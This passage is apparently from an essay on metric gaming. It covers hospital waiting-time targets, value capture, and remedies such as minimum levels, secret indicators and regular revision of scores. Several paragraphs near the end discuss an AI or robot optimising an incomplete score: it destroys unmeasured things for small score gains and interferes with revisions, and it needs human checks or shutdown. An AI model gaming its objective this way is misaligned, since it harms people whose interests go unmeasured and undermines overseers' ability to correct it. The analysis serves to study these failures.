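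The strongest evidence for targets comes from English hospitals. From 2001 the government set maximum waiting times, published each hospital's results and threatened managers' jobs. Scotland had a similar health service without this regime. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Carol Propper and colleagues, 2010) found that waits fell in England relative to Scotland, with no sign that hospitals had neglected other work or that patients' health had suffered. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, 2018) found that the four-hour limit in emergency departments shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and reduced deaths among them by 14 percent, although it also led doctors to admit more people.

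There was also gaming. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), describe a hospital that met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, twenty-five patients lost their sight over two years. The target again omitted a factor, in this case follow-up care, and a national average can easily hide the harm.

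Targets probably worked better for waiting times than for law schools because patients want a shorter wait for its own sake. A hospital that really sees people sooner does some good, even if its only aim is to meet the target. Most indicators of social value, such as survey answers about trust, are further from what people care about.

### When people adopt the score as their own

The agents described so far knew what they valued and chased the score anyway. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries more about agents who forget the difference between their values and the score. *Value Capture* (2024) describes people who start with rich and subtle values, enter a setting that offers a simplified version, usually a number, and come to let that version guide what they do. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and a year later cares about steps, even on a day when a swim or a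 rest would do more good.

People who game a score can still object to it, but value capture removes that safeguard. A volunteer who feels bad about shortening her visits to raise the charity's score can complain to the manager or talk to a journalist. A volunteer whose values have been captured thinks eight short visits are better than four long ones and has no reason to complain. She may also be satisfied with her work, so a survey of volunteers wouldn't reveal the problem.

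In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring systems are so enjoyable in games and so deadening at work. Part of his answer is that players adopt a game's goal only for an evening, and can change the rules or play something else. An institution's metric still applies after the workday ends, and its makers designed it to be easy to collect and compare across many offices, not to suit any particular person's life. Nguyen also draws on Espeland and Sauder's research on law school rankings. Law schools used to differ in their missions, and applicants had to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. Once schools were ranked, many applicants simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them.

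His argument rests mostly on examples, and nobody has good figures on how common value capture is. Adopting a simple number as a goal isn't always a mistake. A man who counts the days since his last drink, for example, wants a goal that he can't reinterpret on a bad evening. Whether the number helps or harms him seems to depend on whether he chose it and can drop it when it stops being useful. Agents usually can't drop a score that their funding depends on.

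### Minimum levels

One remedy is to set minimum levels that no gain elsewhere can offset, as Return on Flourishing does with its thresholds. If the town requires the care agency to spend at least 40 hours on conversation, the agency will stop at 60 hours of nursing. The real value is then √60 + √40, or 14.07, compared with a maximum of 14.14. The town can get most of the benefit without knowing the exact trade-off between nursing and conversation.

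A minimum protects only the things it covers, so protecting conversation requires measuring it. Agents also tend to do just enough to meet the minimum. A school that gains nothing from improving the results of pupils far above or below the pass mark will concentrate on those near it, and an agency with a 40-hour minimum has no reason to offer a 41st hour to someone who needs it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter version, in which the robot must leave everything outside its score unchanged. Any gain in the score is then a real gain. But building such a robot requires identifying everything it must leave unchanged, including many things nobody has written down.

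### Undisclosed indicators

Schools have long used secrecy to discourage gaming. Pupils know the syllabus but not the questions, so the easiest way to pass is usually to learn the subject. A town could collect twenty indicators of companionship and score an agency on three drawn at random at the end of the year. If the agency had worked on only three, the chance that the town drew those same three would be less than one in a thousand. Bevan and Hood recommended more uncertainty of this kind in how the government assessed hospitals.

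Secrecy conflicts with openness, which is an index's best defence. The town can avoid most of this conflict by publishing all twenty indicators in advance and revealing afterwards which three it drew, but it still has to collect the seventeen it won't use that year. Drawing indicators at random also won't help lonely people if companionship isn't among the index's factors.

A cheaper variant is to attach no rewards or penalties to one good measure. Dee and Jacob could use the national test to see which gains were real because schools had no incentive to raise their scores on it. A town could pay charities according to one survey and check the results with another, as long as it didn't tie payments to the second as well.

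### Uncertainty over weights

Hiding or varying the weights is less effective than it sounds. Suppose the town tells the care agency that the weights on nursing and conversation will be either 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.4 and 0.6, with equal probability. An agency that wants the highest average score will use the average weights, 0.6 and 0.4, and put all 100 hours into nursing, just as it would if the town had announced those weights.

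The result changes if the town awards the lower of the two possible scores. With m hours of nursing, the scores are 20 + 0.6m and 60 − 0.2m. The lower score peaks when the two are equal, at 50 hours of each activity, which is also where the real value is highest. The exact match is a coincidence, but the tendency towards balance is general enough to be useful when people disagree about weights. The town would be scoring agents by the least favourable weights that some reasonable resident holds. This can be too cautious, since one resident with extreme views could block a project that everyone else wants. The town would therefore have to limit which weights it allows. A factor that gets zero weight in every version would still be unprotected.

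Some AI researchers would build the uncertainty into the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite Peter Eckersley, who argued in 2018 that AI systems should always be somewhat unsure of their objective. A system that treats its score as inconclusive evidence of what people want has a reason to ask before it does something drastic.

### Regular revision

Counting the care agency's nursing hours was a good idea until the agency reached 50 hours. At the start, one more hour of nursing added about 0.11 to the real value, and one more hour of conversation added about 0.06. At 50 hours of nursing, one more hour of either added the same amount, and from then on the town should have rewarded conversation.

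Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a person who keeps changing the score in this way can make steady progress. At each step, the score should cover the attributes where the next unit of resources does the most good. The robot must not waste resources or interfere with the revisions, and it must move slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot could waste resources, progress would not be guaranteed, because it could destroy a great deal of something unmeasured for a tiny gain in the score, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The process converges on the best possible state if the robot can also hold everything outside its current score constant and the score always includes both the most and the least sensitive attributes.

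The person in this model sees the whole state of the world at every step, including what the score leaves out. A town has to arrange to see this, for example by sending someone to sit in on visits. Recording more than the score requires also shows what the score misses. Kumar and colleagues counted messages that earned no points, so readers can see that the agents in the simulated society stopped talking.

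Revising the formula means that scores from different years are no longer comparable, and agents who did well under the old formula will lobby to keep it. Revision is also often slow. *U.S. News* changed how it counted graduates in school-funded public-interest jobs in 2023, after Yale and other leading law schools had withdrawn from the ranking, and the Human Development Index took twenty years to replace its arithmetic mean. An annual review may be enough for a charity that changes its rota every few months. An AI system that can search through thousands of strategies overnight would need much more frequent reviews, or a limit on how much it can change before someone checks.
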